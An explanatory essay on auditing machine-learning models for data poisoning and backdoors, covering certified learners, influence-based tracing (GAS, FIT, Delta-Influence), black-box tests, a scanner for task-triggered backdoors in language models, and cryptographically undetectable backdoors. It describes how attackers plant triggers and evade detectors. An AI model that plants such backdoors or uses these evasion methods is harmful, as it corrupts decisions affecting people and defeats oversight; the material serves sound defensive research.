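Balcan and colleagues describe a robustly-reliable learner, which gives each answer with a poison budget. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker stayed within that budget and the true rule belongs to a class of rules chosen in advance, such as all straight-line boundaries.

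Suppose the best straight line that approves an applicant disagrees with 20 of the 12,000 files, and the best one that refuses her disagrees with 90. If the true rule is a straight line that fits every honest file, it can disagree only with poisoned files. Any line that refuses her disagrees with at least 90 files, so approval is correct if the attacker corrupted fewer than 90. If the auditor thinks 120 files may be poisoned, the true rule could either approve or refuse her, and the method has to abstain. Balcan and colleagues prove that no other method could safely answer in that case, because the data would look the same whichever rule was true.

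No rule fits every honest loan file. Balcan and colleagues have a version of their method for such tasks, but its guarantee is weaker. An attacker can cause a mistake only where every rule with a low error rate would also be wrong.

The method fails for flexible models even without poison. It must abstain whenever two rules in the class fit the data perfectly but disagree about an applicant. A large neural network can fit all the training files and still give either answer for a new applicant, so the method would abstain for almost everyone.

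*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) deals with this by also measuring the complexity of each rule. The user supplies a poison budget, and the method returns an answer with two complexity levels. The lower level is the complexity of the simplest rule that gives this answer and disagrees with no more files than the budget allows. The higher level is the complexity of the simplest rule that stays within the same budget but gives a different answer. The answer is correct if the true rule's complexity is below the higher level and the attacker added no more files than the budget allows.

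For example, suppose the lender looks only at income and measures complexity by how often the decision switches as income rises. Nearly everyone in the files who earned more than €30,000 repaid, and nearly everyone who earned less defaulted. A rule that approves an applicant with €50,000 needs one switch, at €30,000, but a rule that refuses him needs three, because it also has to switch to refusal just below €50,000 and back just above. Approval is therefore correct if the true rule has fewer than three switches. An applicant who earns more than anyone in the files gets a weaker guarantee, because a rule that refuses her needs only two switches.

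Someone still has to decide how complicated the true rule can be, and the data can't settle that. For example, people who fish for a living might be a real exception that a simple rule gets wrong. The general method also has to solve a new training problem for each applicant, although Blum and Saless found faster algorithms for some special cases.

### What a certificate tells the applicant

If the models refused an applicant by 150 votes to 100, she could learn that no attacker who added or removed up to 24 files caused the refusal, because the same method would have refused her without the attack. This is much more specific than anything she could learn from the lender's accuracy figures. If the vote was 130 to 120, the certificate would cover only four changes, but a close vote isn't evidence of an attack.

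The certificate applies only if the amount of poison is within the estimated budget. If the auditor estimates three dishonest brokers and there were 30, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to what happened. The certificate also covers only the training files, not the finished models, a shared starting model or the application.

The trainer also has to be honest, because a dishonest one could make up the votes. It could also train the models with many hash functions or random seeds and keep the version in which a close vote goes against the applicant. The lender should therefore log the hash function and the seeds before it collects the data. An auditor with the files can then check the partitions and retrain a random sample of the models, which takes little compute when each was trained on only 48 files.

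A lender that trained one ordinary model can't get a vote certificate for decisions it has already made. It can train 250 new models on the old files and run the applicant's data through them, but the certificate will apply only to the new vote. If that vote is also to refuse her, by a wide margin, a small number of poisoned files probably doesn't explain the original refusal. If the vote is to approve her, the auditor has a reason to look further, though the new models may just be less accurate.

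## Tracing one prediction back to its training records

A certificate doesn't show which files led to a decision. An auditor can try to work out which ones caused the refusal if they have the model, its 12,000 training files, and proof that the lender used no others.

### The leave-one-out effect

The obvious test is to remove one file, retrain the model on the rest and see what happens to the applicant's prediction. The change is the file's leave-one-out effect:

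leave-one-out effect of record i = target's prediction without record i − target's prediction with all records

For 12,000 files, this means retraining the model 12,000 times. A lender could do that for a simple credit-scoring model, but not for a large neural network.

This measure would have some problems even with unlimited computing power. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that it is very sensitive to the randomness of retraining, because two networks trained on the same data can give the same applicant different answers. It can also miss records that act together. If an attacker planted two identical files, removing one would leave the other to cause the same harm, so each might have a leave-one-out effect of zero.

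### Influence functions

An influence score estimates how much one record contributed to one prediction, without any retraining. The best-known kind, the influence function, comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the formula as

influence of record i ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(record i)

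with everything calculated at the model's final weights. It is easiest to read from right to left.

The gradient ∇ℓ(record i) determines how the record moves the weights during training. At the end of training, the gradients of all n records average to zero. Removing record i's term from that average shifts it away from zero by 1/n of the record's gradient.

H is the Hessian, a table of how much each slope of the average loss changes when each weight changes, so it describes how sharply the loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the imbalance into a movement of the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less.

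The formula then uses the target's gradient to convert this movement into a change in the target's loss. The auditor may not know the right answer for the target, so the formula uses the model's own answer as the label. A positive score means the record supports that answer, and the model would fit that answer less well without the record.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a language model with 125 million weights, which is small by current standards, it has about 16 quadrillion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, which describes each layer's curvature with much smaller tables.

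The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that this is usually false for neural networks. Developers rarely train them until the weights stop changing, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The standard corrections make the calculation possible, but the result may no longer estimate the leave-one-out effect.

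### A decisive record with a score of zero

The formula can be badly wrong even when its assumptions hold. For example, a model with two weights might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where 1 means "repaid" and −1 means "defaulted". Every ordinary record has the features (1, 0) and the value 1. An attacker adds one record with the features (1, 1) and the false value −1. The target, an applicant who would have repaid, has the same features as the attacker's record.

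Least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, picks the weights that make the total squared error as small as possible. Here the weights (1, −2) bring it to zero:

- ordinary records: 1 × 1 + (−2) × 0 = 1
- poisoned record and target: 1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1

The target gets −1 and everyone else still gets the right answer. Without the poisoned record, w₁ would still be 1, but w₂ could be anything, because every remaining record has a zero in the second position. Training that starts from zero weights would leave w₂ at zero, which is the solution with the smallest weights and gives the target 1. The poisoned record's leave-one-out effect is therefore 2, because removing it moves the target from −1 (refusal) to 1 (approval).

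Its influence score is zero. If the loss is half the squared error, a record's gradient is

(prediction − value) × features

The model predicts −1 for the poisoned record, which is the record's value, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the formula equals zero.

The reason is that an influence function estimates the effect of removing a record by extrapolating linearly from the effect of a tiny change in how much the record counts. Suppose the poisoned record counted for only a thousandth as much as the others. The weights (1, −2) would still be the only ones that fit every record, so the prediction would stay the same. It changes only when the record is removed completely.

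Like the direction v in the earlier account of feature collision, the second feature lets an attacker change the target's score without affecting any clean record. Large networks have many such directions and fit most of their training records almost perfectly, so the same failure is likely in practice.

### TracIn

Another method, TracIn, looks at what happened during training as well as at the final weights. As in gradient matching, a step that reduces the loss on one record also reduces the target's if their gradients point in broadly the same direction. TracIn adds up these effects over checkpoints saved during training. Leaving out a constant for the batch size, the version that Hammoudeh and Lowd found more accurate is

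TracIn(i, target) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(record i; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(target; θₜ)

where θₜ are the weights at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the step size. The original version counts only the steps in which the program used record i, so two identical records can get very different scores depending on when their turns came. This one scores every record at every checkpoint.

In the two-feature example, suppose the first checkpoint has zero weights, so the model predicts 0 for everyone. The target's gradient uses −1, the value the finished model will predict.

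| Record | Gradient at zero weights | Product with the target's gradient | Cosine with the target's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, with value −1 | (1, 1) | | |
| Poisoned record | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary record | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.71 |

At this checkpoint, TracIn correctly identifies the poisoned record as pushing the target's prediction towards −1. But the signal fades as the model learns. When the weights are close to (1, −1.9), the model predicts about −0.9 for both the poisoned record and the target, both gradients have shrunk to about (0.1, 0.1), and their dot product is 0.02. That checkpoint adds a hundredth as much to the total as the first, although the record still pushes the target's prediction in the same direction.

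### Removing the low-loss penalty

Records that a model fits well have small gradients, so the usual tracing methods rank them as unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this problem the low-loss penalty. Poisoned records are often among the best fitted, because they reinforce one another and share a feature that is easy to learn.

Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". The networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane. For most of the training, the loss on the zeros was several orders of magnitude smaller than the loss on the photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd then used four existing methods to look for the training records responsible for the classification of a new zero. None consistently ranked a handwritten zero among the five most influential records, and influence functions returned pictures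 of frogs.

Their solution is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn, this gives a score they call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS(i, target) = Σₜ ηₜ × cosine of the angle between the two gradients at checkpoint t

In the two-feature example, the poisoned record has a cosine of 1 both at zero weights and near the end of training. Ordinary records have a cosine of −0.71. At the final weights, the poisoned record's gradient is exactly zero. GAS can't use a checkpoint where a gradient is zero, so it needs earlier checkpoints.

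Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the methods on four attacks. One added a short burst of noise to recordings of spoken digits, and another made small changes to pictures, such as adding a single bright pixel. A third targeted one short movie review, and the fourth was the clean-label Convex Polytope attack on one picture. The table averages their results. A score of 1 means every poisoned record ranked above every clean one, and a random ranking would score close to the poisoned share of the data.

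| Attack | Poisoned records | Influence functions | TracIn | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21–28, with 3,000 clean | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Picture backdoor | 150 of 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Film review | 50, with 67,349 clean | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.998 |
| Clean-label picture | 50 of 25,000 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

GAS did best on all four. Influence functions were almost useless on the film reviews, where the model was largest.

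Hammoudeh and Lowd also measured false positives among the training records. They removed the records with the highest scores, retrained the model and repeated this until the target's answer changed. With GAS, they removed an average of 0.02% of the clean records for the film reviews (about 13 records), 0.02% for the clean-label pictures (about 5), 0.07% for speech (about 2) and 0.50% for the picture backdoor (about 50). Peri and colleagues' nearest-neighbour filter removed 4.3% of the clean records against the same clean-label attack. A filter has to judge every record without knowing the target, whereas an auditor who starts from one decision can ignore records that have little to do with it.

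The lender needs to have saved checkpoints during training. When Hammoudeh and Lowd used only the final weights on three versions of the clean-label attack, the GAS scores fell from 0.89–0.96 to 0.60–0.84.

### Finding the target

So far the auditor has known which decision to examine. Hammoudeh and Lowd also developed a method called FIT, which searches for the target. A small number of poisoned records must have a strong influence on the target, or they could not change its answer, while most other people's predictions depend weakly on many records. FIT therefore looks for people with unusually many strong influences:

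1. Calculate the GAS score of every training record for each person's prediction.
2. For each person, measure how far each score lies above that person's median, in units of the typical spread of the scores.
3. Take the tenth-highest result as that person's suspicion score.
4. Rank people by this score, preferably comparing them only with others who received the same answer.

The next table gives the results and the time taken to calculate the influence scores on one Nvidia K80, a graphics processor that was already old in 2022. A ranking score of 1 means all the targets were at the top of the list. If there is only one target, the score is 1 divided by its position in the list, so a target in second place scores 0.5.

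| Attack | Inputs ranked | FIT's ranking score | Time for one input alone | Time per input in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 10 targets, 220 others | 0.98 | 43 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Picture backdoor | 35 targets, 250 others | 0.95 | 2.6 hours | 25 minutes |
| Film review | 1 target, 125 others | 0.98 | 7.7 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Clean-label picture | 1 target, 450 others | 0.83 | 6.7 hours | 35 minutes |

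These times rule out checking a large population. At eight minutes each, a million applicants would take about 15 years on that processor. Newer hardware is much faster, and a quick first pass can pick out the most suspicious cases for a full check. Checking a few complaints would be practical for most models, and almost instant for a credit score with 21 weights.

False alarms about people are harder to assess because FIT ranks people without deciding whether any of them was targeted. Someone comes first even if nobody has attacked the model. In the clean-label tests, the target ranked first of 451 pictures about three times in four, and in the remaining tests a picture that wasn't the target came first. A lender with a million applicants would have far more people who might outrank the target.

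The best settings depend on the type of attack. When Hammoudeh and Lowd normalised each layer of the network separately, the average ranking score rose to 0.99 on the picture backdoor but fell to 0.48 on the clean-label attack. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect can't tell which version to use.

FIT can also miss very small attacks. If the suspicion score is a person's tenth-highest result, an attack with fewer than ten poisoned records may not affect it. (Hammoudeh and Lowd used the second-highest for the clean-label pictures.) Yet one poisoned record can be enough, as with feature collision. An auditor could use the highest result instead, but then FIT would also flag people with rare but genuine circumstances. For example, an applicant who fishes for a living may get the right decision because of one similar file, which would look just like an attack with a single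 record.

A correct decision can also look like an attack. In one experiment, a backdoor was meant to make the model classify cars as dogs, and Hammoudeh and Lowd added its trigger to pictures of real dogs. Depending on the trigger, the correct decision could be mistaken for an attack in 5% to 20% of cases. When they used GAS to find influential records and removed them until the answer changed, they had to delete 34% to 51% of the clean data, and the models lost 12 to 21 percentage points of accuracy. An auditor should set a limit on removals in advance, because removing enough data will change almost any answer.

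Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who knew about GAS and designed the clean-label pictures to score low on it. The ranking score for the poisoned records fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the target's average position in FIT's list slipped only from 1.16 to 1.28. The attack's success rate fell only from 64.3% to 63.1%, but a stronger effort to hide cut it to 4.8%. These results are encouraging, but limited memory on the graphics processors forced the researchers to use a weaker attack than the one in their main tests, which succeeded 77.9% of the time. An attacker with better hardware might do more damage while staying hidden.

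### Comparing scores before and after a change

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal as *Delta-Influence*, 2026) starts from one picture that the attack is known to have affected and calculates every training record's influence on the model's wrong answer. It then pairs the picture with a random different label, alters the picture by flipping, blurring or recolouring it, and calculates every record's influence again.

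These changes break the link between the poisoned records and the wrong answer, so the poisoned records' scores fall sharply. A clean record's score may also fall after one change, but rarely after nearly all of them. The method therefore makes the comparison for several changes and flags the records whose scores drop almost every time.

The influence scores come from EK-FAC, which Li and colleagues also tested on its own. They used three attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table shows the share of poisoned records each method found and, in brackets, the share of flagged records that were poisoned.

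| Attack | Dataset | EK-FAC alone | Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | CIFAR-10 | 100% (2.9%) | 100% (13.3%) |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | CIFAR-100 | 96.8% (0.9%) | 100% (2.9%) |
| Small patch in the corner | CIFAR-10 | 67.1% (2.8%) | 99.1% (17.6%) |
| Small patch in the corner | CIFAR-100 | 70.0% (3.2%) | 96.9% (37.3%) |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 17.4% (0.8%) | 19.4% (3.3%) |
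| Gradient matching | CIFAR-100 | 47.2% (0.4%) | 62.4% (2.1%) |

Li and colleagues then retrained each model without the flagged records and counted the attack as removed if it succeeded less than 5% of the time. Delta-Influence removed the attack in all six cases, but EK-FAC alone failed in three. On Imagenette, a set of larger pictures from ten classes, both methods removed every attack, but using EK-FAC alone flagged more clean records and made the retrained models less accurate.

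Removing the records that Delta-Influence flagged completely stopped the gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10, although the nearly 3,000 flagged records included only about 97 of the 500 poisoned pictures. Its ranking of poisoned against clean records was worse than chance, scoring 0.38 where guessing scores 0.5. Removing the other 400 or so poisoned pictures instead left the attack working every time, so most of the poisoned pictures evidently did nothing, as the EPIC experiments had also suggested. For an auditor, finding the records that changed the decision matters more than finding every record the attacker touched.

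As with the filters, most of the flagged records were clean, about 29 of every 30 pictures in that test.

The list of flagged records is more accurate when more victims are known. In the patch attack on Imagenette, the share of flagged records that were poisoned rose from 49% with one known victim to 67% with five. This helps with a backdoor that affects many people, but an attack on one applicant has only one victim. The trace should also start from the wrong decision rather than from a suspicious training record. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned picture in the gradient-matching test on CIFAR-10, removed the flagged records and retrained the model, the attack still succeeded every time.

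A lender would have to adapt the method, since a loan file can't be flipped or blurred like an image. It could still switch "refuse" to "approve" and see which files' scores drop. When Li and colleagues changed only the label, they found at least 97% of the poisoned records in the two backdoor attacks, but no more than 6.3% of the flagged records were poisoned. The auditor also needs to know that the refusal was wrong, which is often what is in dispute.

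### The same idea in language models

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) applied a similar comparison to a small language model fine-tuned on 50,000 records. In 1,000 of these, a fixed name replaced people's names and the label was falsely positive. Li calculated each record's influence on a set of test texts, then reversed the sentiment of the texts and calculated it again. A normal record's influence should change sign, so Li flagged records whose influence was strong and kept the same sign.

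The method flagged 653 records, of which 23 were poisoned. Choosing 653 at random would have found about 13. Li reports that retraining without the flagged records returned the model's share of positive answers to near that of a clean model. But 977 poisoned records were still in the data, so removing 23 is unlikely to explain the recovery. The attack was also weak, raising the share of positive answers across all tasks only from 62.1% to 64.4%.

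Li says the method requires no prior knowledge of the attack. However, the experiment used the 100 test texts with the highest concentration of the trigger, and an auditor would not know the trigger. The calculation is practical, since scoring all 50,000 records took less than two hours on one modern graphics processor.

### What a high score is evidence of

In most of these tests, the researchers knew which records were poisoned, but an auditor has only the scores and needs to know whether a high score means that a record helped cause the prediction. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether it does in language models they trained from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

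Researchers tested whether three kinds of influence score could identify the training texts that taught a model a particular property, such as a rule of grammar or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They trained one model on all the texts and another without the texts that contained the property. If only the first model learned the property, it must have come from those texts, and the researchers could then check whether each kind of score ranked them highly.

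The texts with high scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself. The number that did, and the way the others were relevant, depended on the property, the size of the model and the method. A text may score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. In the lender's case, a file might score highly because it comes from the applicant's town, even if it had nothing to do with the refusal.

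Sindlinger and colleagues also normalised their scores by the length of the gradients, much as GAS does, so normalising doesn't solve this problem. They cite earlier work in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases, and another study in which an ordinary keyword search was better than an influence method at finding texts that state a fact. An auditor should therefore also run a simple search for files that closely resemble the applicant's, which takes very little computation.

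Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether removing influential records has the predicted effect. They fine-tuned four language models with between 1 and 7 billion weights and used EK-FAC to select the records estimated to most encourage or discourage the models from declining unanswerable questions. Deleting these records or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and didn't reliably work better than doing the same to random records. Rewriting the answers in the selected records changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting random ones. The selected records could therefore be used to change the behaviour, but they were not necessarily the ones that had produced it. Attackers can use influence estimates too. According to Luo and colleagues, *Infusion* (2026) uses them to select and alter records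 for targeted poisoning, though it worked reliably only on image models.

These results are compatible with Hammoudeh and Lowd's. A language model may learn a rule of grammar or a habit of declining questions from thousands of texts, so no small group of them is responsible. A targeted attack usually depends on a few records that all push one prediction in the same direction, which is what GAS was designed for. But the auditor doesn't know in advance which situation applies, and the method will still list ten records as the most influential even if the applicant's refusal came from thousands of ordinary files.

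Knowing where each file came from can make that list more useful. The three doubtful brokers supplied 1% of the lender's files. If influence had nothing to do with the broker, a top ten would contain 0.1 of their files on average, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 9,000. A list with six of their files would deserve close attention, but it could still have an innocent explanation, for instance if the applicant came through one of these brokers and resembles its other clients. The auditor should make the same list for several similar applicants and see whether those files appear there too. If they stand out only for this applicant, the next step is to retrain the model without them and see whether it still refuses the applicant.

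## Testing a finished model without its training data

An auditor may never see the training files. The lender may refuse to hand them over, or it may have bought the model from a company that keeps its data secret. The auditor can then only send inputs to the model and look at its answers, or at best also examine its weights.

### Changing only the name

The simplest test is to resubmit the applicant's file under another person's name and address, with every financial detail unchanged. If the refusal turns into an approval, the decision depended on her name or address. This matters to the lender whatever the cause, but it doesn't prove an attack, because a clean model may have learned that people with certain surnames or postcodes default more often.

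To distinguish bias against a group from a backdoor aimed at one person, the auditor can try 200 substitutes, including people from the same town and people with similar names. If the model refuses the file under most of the similar names, it has probably learned a bias against a group. If it refuses only under her name, it is treating her differently from everyone else tested, as a model with an identity backdoor would.

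The 1-in-201 probability of this happening by chance applies to an applicant picked at random. It doesn't apply here, because the auditor is testing this applicant after the model refused her. Among a million applicants, some will have borderline files that even a clean model would decide differently under another name. A better test is to put her name on 30 strong applications that the model approves comfortably under other names. If it refuses most of them, a borderline decision is no longer a plausible explanation. A language model's answers vary, so the auditor should run each file many times.

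If changing the name doesn't change the model's output, the model may still be poisoned. The name may not be one of its inputs, or the attacker may have targeted the exact combination of income and debts in her file. The auditor then has to vary those figures instead.

### Many photographs of one person

Comparing ordinary photographs of the traveller with each other would quickly expose the backdoor described earlier, which keeps a passport gate from recognising that person. Ten photographs make 45 pairs, and the system would probably fail to match about 44 of them.

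If an attacker has merged the traveller with somebody else, the auditor has to find the other person, perhaps by searching a database of faces. Suppose a clean system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 1,000. A search of 10,000 strangers would produce about ten false matches. Comparing several photographs of each match should help, since a chance match is less likely to persist across different poses and lighting. If the other person isn't in the database, the search won't find them.

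Zehavi and colleagues, who designed both these backdoors, propose checking whether the last grid of weights is missing a dimension, but they also describe a backdoor variant that avoids this check.

### Comparing with a second model

Two independently trained models are unlikely to contain the same backdoor. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) uses this to check face recognition systems while they are running. Two models convert the same photograph into vectors in different feature spaces. A translator, a single matrix fitted on unlabelled photographs of other people, maps one model's vector into the other's space. If the angle between the two vectors is too large, the system treats the result as untrustworthy. Neither model has to be clean, as long as they don't share a backdoor.

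Unnervik and colleagues tested pairing on backdoors triggered by artificial patterns, a checkerboard and a small square, rather than by a person's identity. The geometry of identity backdoors suggests that pairing would catch some of them too. Hiding a person removes the component that all their embedding vectors share, and a translator fitted on other faces cannot restore it. Merging two people moves each person's vectors only about 45 degrees, so the disagreement between the paired models would be smaller and easier to miss.

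To check a loan decision, the auditor can run the applicant's file through a second model and compare the results, but unpoisoned models can disagree too. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and network design. The models in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In all but two cases, a statistical test could not distinguish a model's accuracy from that of the best in its group. Yet some of the models disagreed on 1.2% of blood cell images with one design, and on 50% of breast ultrasounds with another.

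Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb that two independently trained models with well-calibrated confidence disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Two loan models with 95% accuracy would then disagree about roughly 50,000 of a million applicants, half the theoretical maximum. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) also found that disagreement can be far below the worst case. Even so, if one attack is hidden among 50,000 ordinary disagreements, disagreement with a single second model is weak evidence of an attack.

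Comparing the lender's model with 50 others is better than comparing it with one. If all 50 approve the applicant and only the lender's refuses, the auditor can check how unusual that is by running the same 51 models on 10,000 other files. If the lender's model disagrees with all 50 others on 20 of those files, it would do so on about 2,000 of the million, probably without any attack. If it never does so on the 10,000 files, the refusal deserves a closer look.

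The second models need to be trained on separate data. Models trained on the same poisoned files may all make the same wrong decision, so their agreement doesn't rule out poisoning. A model from another lender avoids this problem, but because it was trained on different borrowers' data, it will disagree more often for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

### Why trigger searches miss identities

Other tests try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. The best known, Neural Cleanse, looks for a pattern that makes the model give one particular label to any picture. It covers part of each picture x with a pattern p:

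x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

Here m sets how much of each pixel the pattern covers. For each label, the program searches for the smallest m that works. If nine labels need a pattern covering a fifth of the picture and the tenth needs only a small sticker, the tenth label is suspicious. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that faint patterns spread over the whole picture are much harder to find this way.

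A trigger is even harder to reconstruct when it is a person's face, because a face isn't a small addition to someone else's photograph. Passport systems also have no fixed list of labels to search, and hiding a person doesn't move them to any particular label. Zehavi and colleagues therefore expect trigger reconstruction to fail against their backdoors. A loan model has only two labels, too few for one to stand out from the rest.

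In text, a name is a short string, so a search for it is more likely to succeed in principle. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested a published scanner that gets a language model to repeat text it has memorised and then tests recurring strings as possible triggers. The scanner caught two of four models with triggers made of words, but none of 18 models in which a type of task was the trigger. It still extracted fragments of the planted content from all 18, so an auditor who read the output might have noticed something odd. None of these backdoors used a person's name as the trigger.

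### Localize-and-Detect

Sun and colleagues developed a method for detecting task triggers, which make a poisoned model insert a chosen word or sentence whenever a user requests a particular kind of task, such as writing a poem. To use the method, an auditor must be able to query both the fine-tuned model and its base model.

1. The auditor draws up a list of tasks with sample requests. The experiments used 141 tasks and 4,229 requests, with at most 30 per task.
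2. The base model answers each request in up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the request and this answer, and at each position the auditor records the probabilities they give to the next token.
3. The auditor measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities, p and q, are. With m as their average, (p + q)/2, the distance is ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), which is zero if the models agree exactly.
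4. Averaging the distances gives each task a score, and the three tasks with the highest scores go on to the next stage.
5. Both models answer the requests for these three tasks again, three times each, for up to 90 answers per task. The auditor looks for strings of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. Each string must also contain a meaningful word that is in neither the request nor the base model's answers.
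6. If one such string appears in at least 60% of the answers to a task, the auditor reports the model as poisoned and names the task.

The second stage is necessary because ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's predictions too. In the main tests, the highest-ranked task often ranked high in clean models as well.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models from two families. Each model was trained on 1,000 clean records and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

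| | Llama, 8 billion weights | Qwen, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Target task among the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Planted content found when the auditor already knows the task | 64 | 68 |
| Poisoning reported with the correct task | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models wrongly reported | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

The method gave the correct task for 117 of the 216, or 54%. It did better on strong attacks. Among the Llama models, it caught 45 of the 53 that produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers. Many of the others were weak, but an attack that works half the time still harms people.

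False alarms were rare. In a larger set of 30 clean models, the method wrongly flagged one, because fine-tuning had taught that model to keep writing "make sure" in summaries of dialogues. In another 48 clean models, each fine-tuned on a different task, it wrongly flagged one or two, depending on the random sampling. But the researchers had refined their rules after looking at false alarms on clean models from the same study, so the rate could be higher on other models.

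Access to the weights didn't help much. Comparing the two models' internal states ranked the target task in the top three for at most 29 of the Llama models, while comparing their predictions did so for 73. The internal comparison worked much better with a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, but an auditor is unlikely to have one.

The result depends heavily on what else the model has learned. When Sun and colleagues raised the number of ordinary training tasks from 20 to 100, correct reports fell from eight out of 12 to one, because other tasks pushed the target out of the top three. Checking the top ten brought the number back to eight. Attackers can also escape detection by varying the wording. In a small test, an attack that rotated five versions of the planted content went undetected and still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

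### A list of people

The method works only if the target task is on the auditor's list. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean and identified the wrong task for the other eight. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that unlisted tasks are safe. It is also weak evidence against a backdoor that was already in the base model, since the base model and the finished model would behave the same way.

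An auditor worried about named individuals would need a list of people instead of tasks, with perhaps 30 loan files under each name. For one complaint, the list could be the applicant and a few hundred similar people. To search for unknown victims, it would have to include everyone the lender might assess. Judging by the experiments' running times, ranking takes roughly two seconds per entry on one modern graphics processor, so a million people would take about three weeks. That is feasible, but finding one person among a million is much harder than finding one task among 141. When Sun and colleagues skipped the ranking and searched for planted content in all 141 tasks, they wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

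The second stage would also have to change, because it searches for new words and the base model already uses "refused". The auditor would have to compare how often the model refuses the same files under different names, which is the name-swapping test again. The list could still miss the victim if the model responds to her nickname or to her address and employer together.

### Undetectable backdoors

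Testing is hopeless against some backdoors, however long an auditor spends on it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires a company to train its loan model. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly tells paying customers which insignificant digits of their applications to change so that the model approves them.

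Their first construction uses digital signatures, like those a broker might put on a loan file. The trainer treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and builds a signature checker into the model. Ordinary applications don't contain a valid signature, so they get the original model's output. When the signature is valid, the checker replaces that output with whatever answer the trainer wants. Producing a valid signature requires the private key, so an auditor without the key would have to forge one to see the backdoor work.

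Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient program can tell the model from a clean one by sending inputs and reading the answers. An efficient program is one whose running time grows manageably as the problem gets larger. The construction based on digital signatures achieves this for any model, if secure signatures exist. It doesn't hide the signature checker from someone who can read the weights, and Eggen and colleagues describe the checker as easy to find that way.

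White-box undetectability is stronger, because the auditor also gets the complete weights and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two kinds of small network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In one of these, the decision is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

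Training adjusts the weights wᵢ but doesn't change the random weights gᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret direction s and draws the gᵢ so that each gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a wave, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. Distinguishing these gᵢ from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. But anyone who obtains both the original and changed versions of an application can recover s by subtracting the original from the changed version.

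Three papers from 2026 extend white-box undetectability to deeper networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a backdoor can be almost undetectable even to someone with unlimited computing power. Their backdoor lets the trainer change an input a great deal while the output stays almost the same. They also point out that the older cosine backdoor is weak, because an attacker without the secret can do better than its owner. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove a result for standard image classifiers, but accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer who knew the original figure might notice. Eggen and colleagues object that this proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model with random noise added, not with the clean model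 itself. For their own attack on image classifiers, they offer a conjecture rather than a proof.

| Construction | What the auditor can see | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Answers only | Any |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the later ones |
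| Choudhary and colleagues | All weights | Image classifiers, compared with a noisy copy |
| Eggen and colleagues | All weights | Image classifiers; conjectured |

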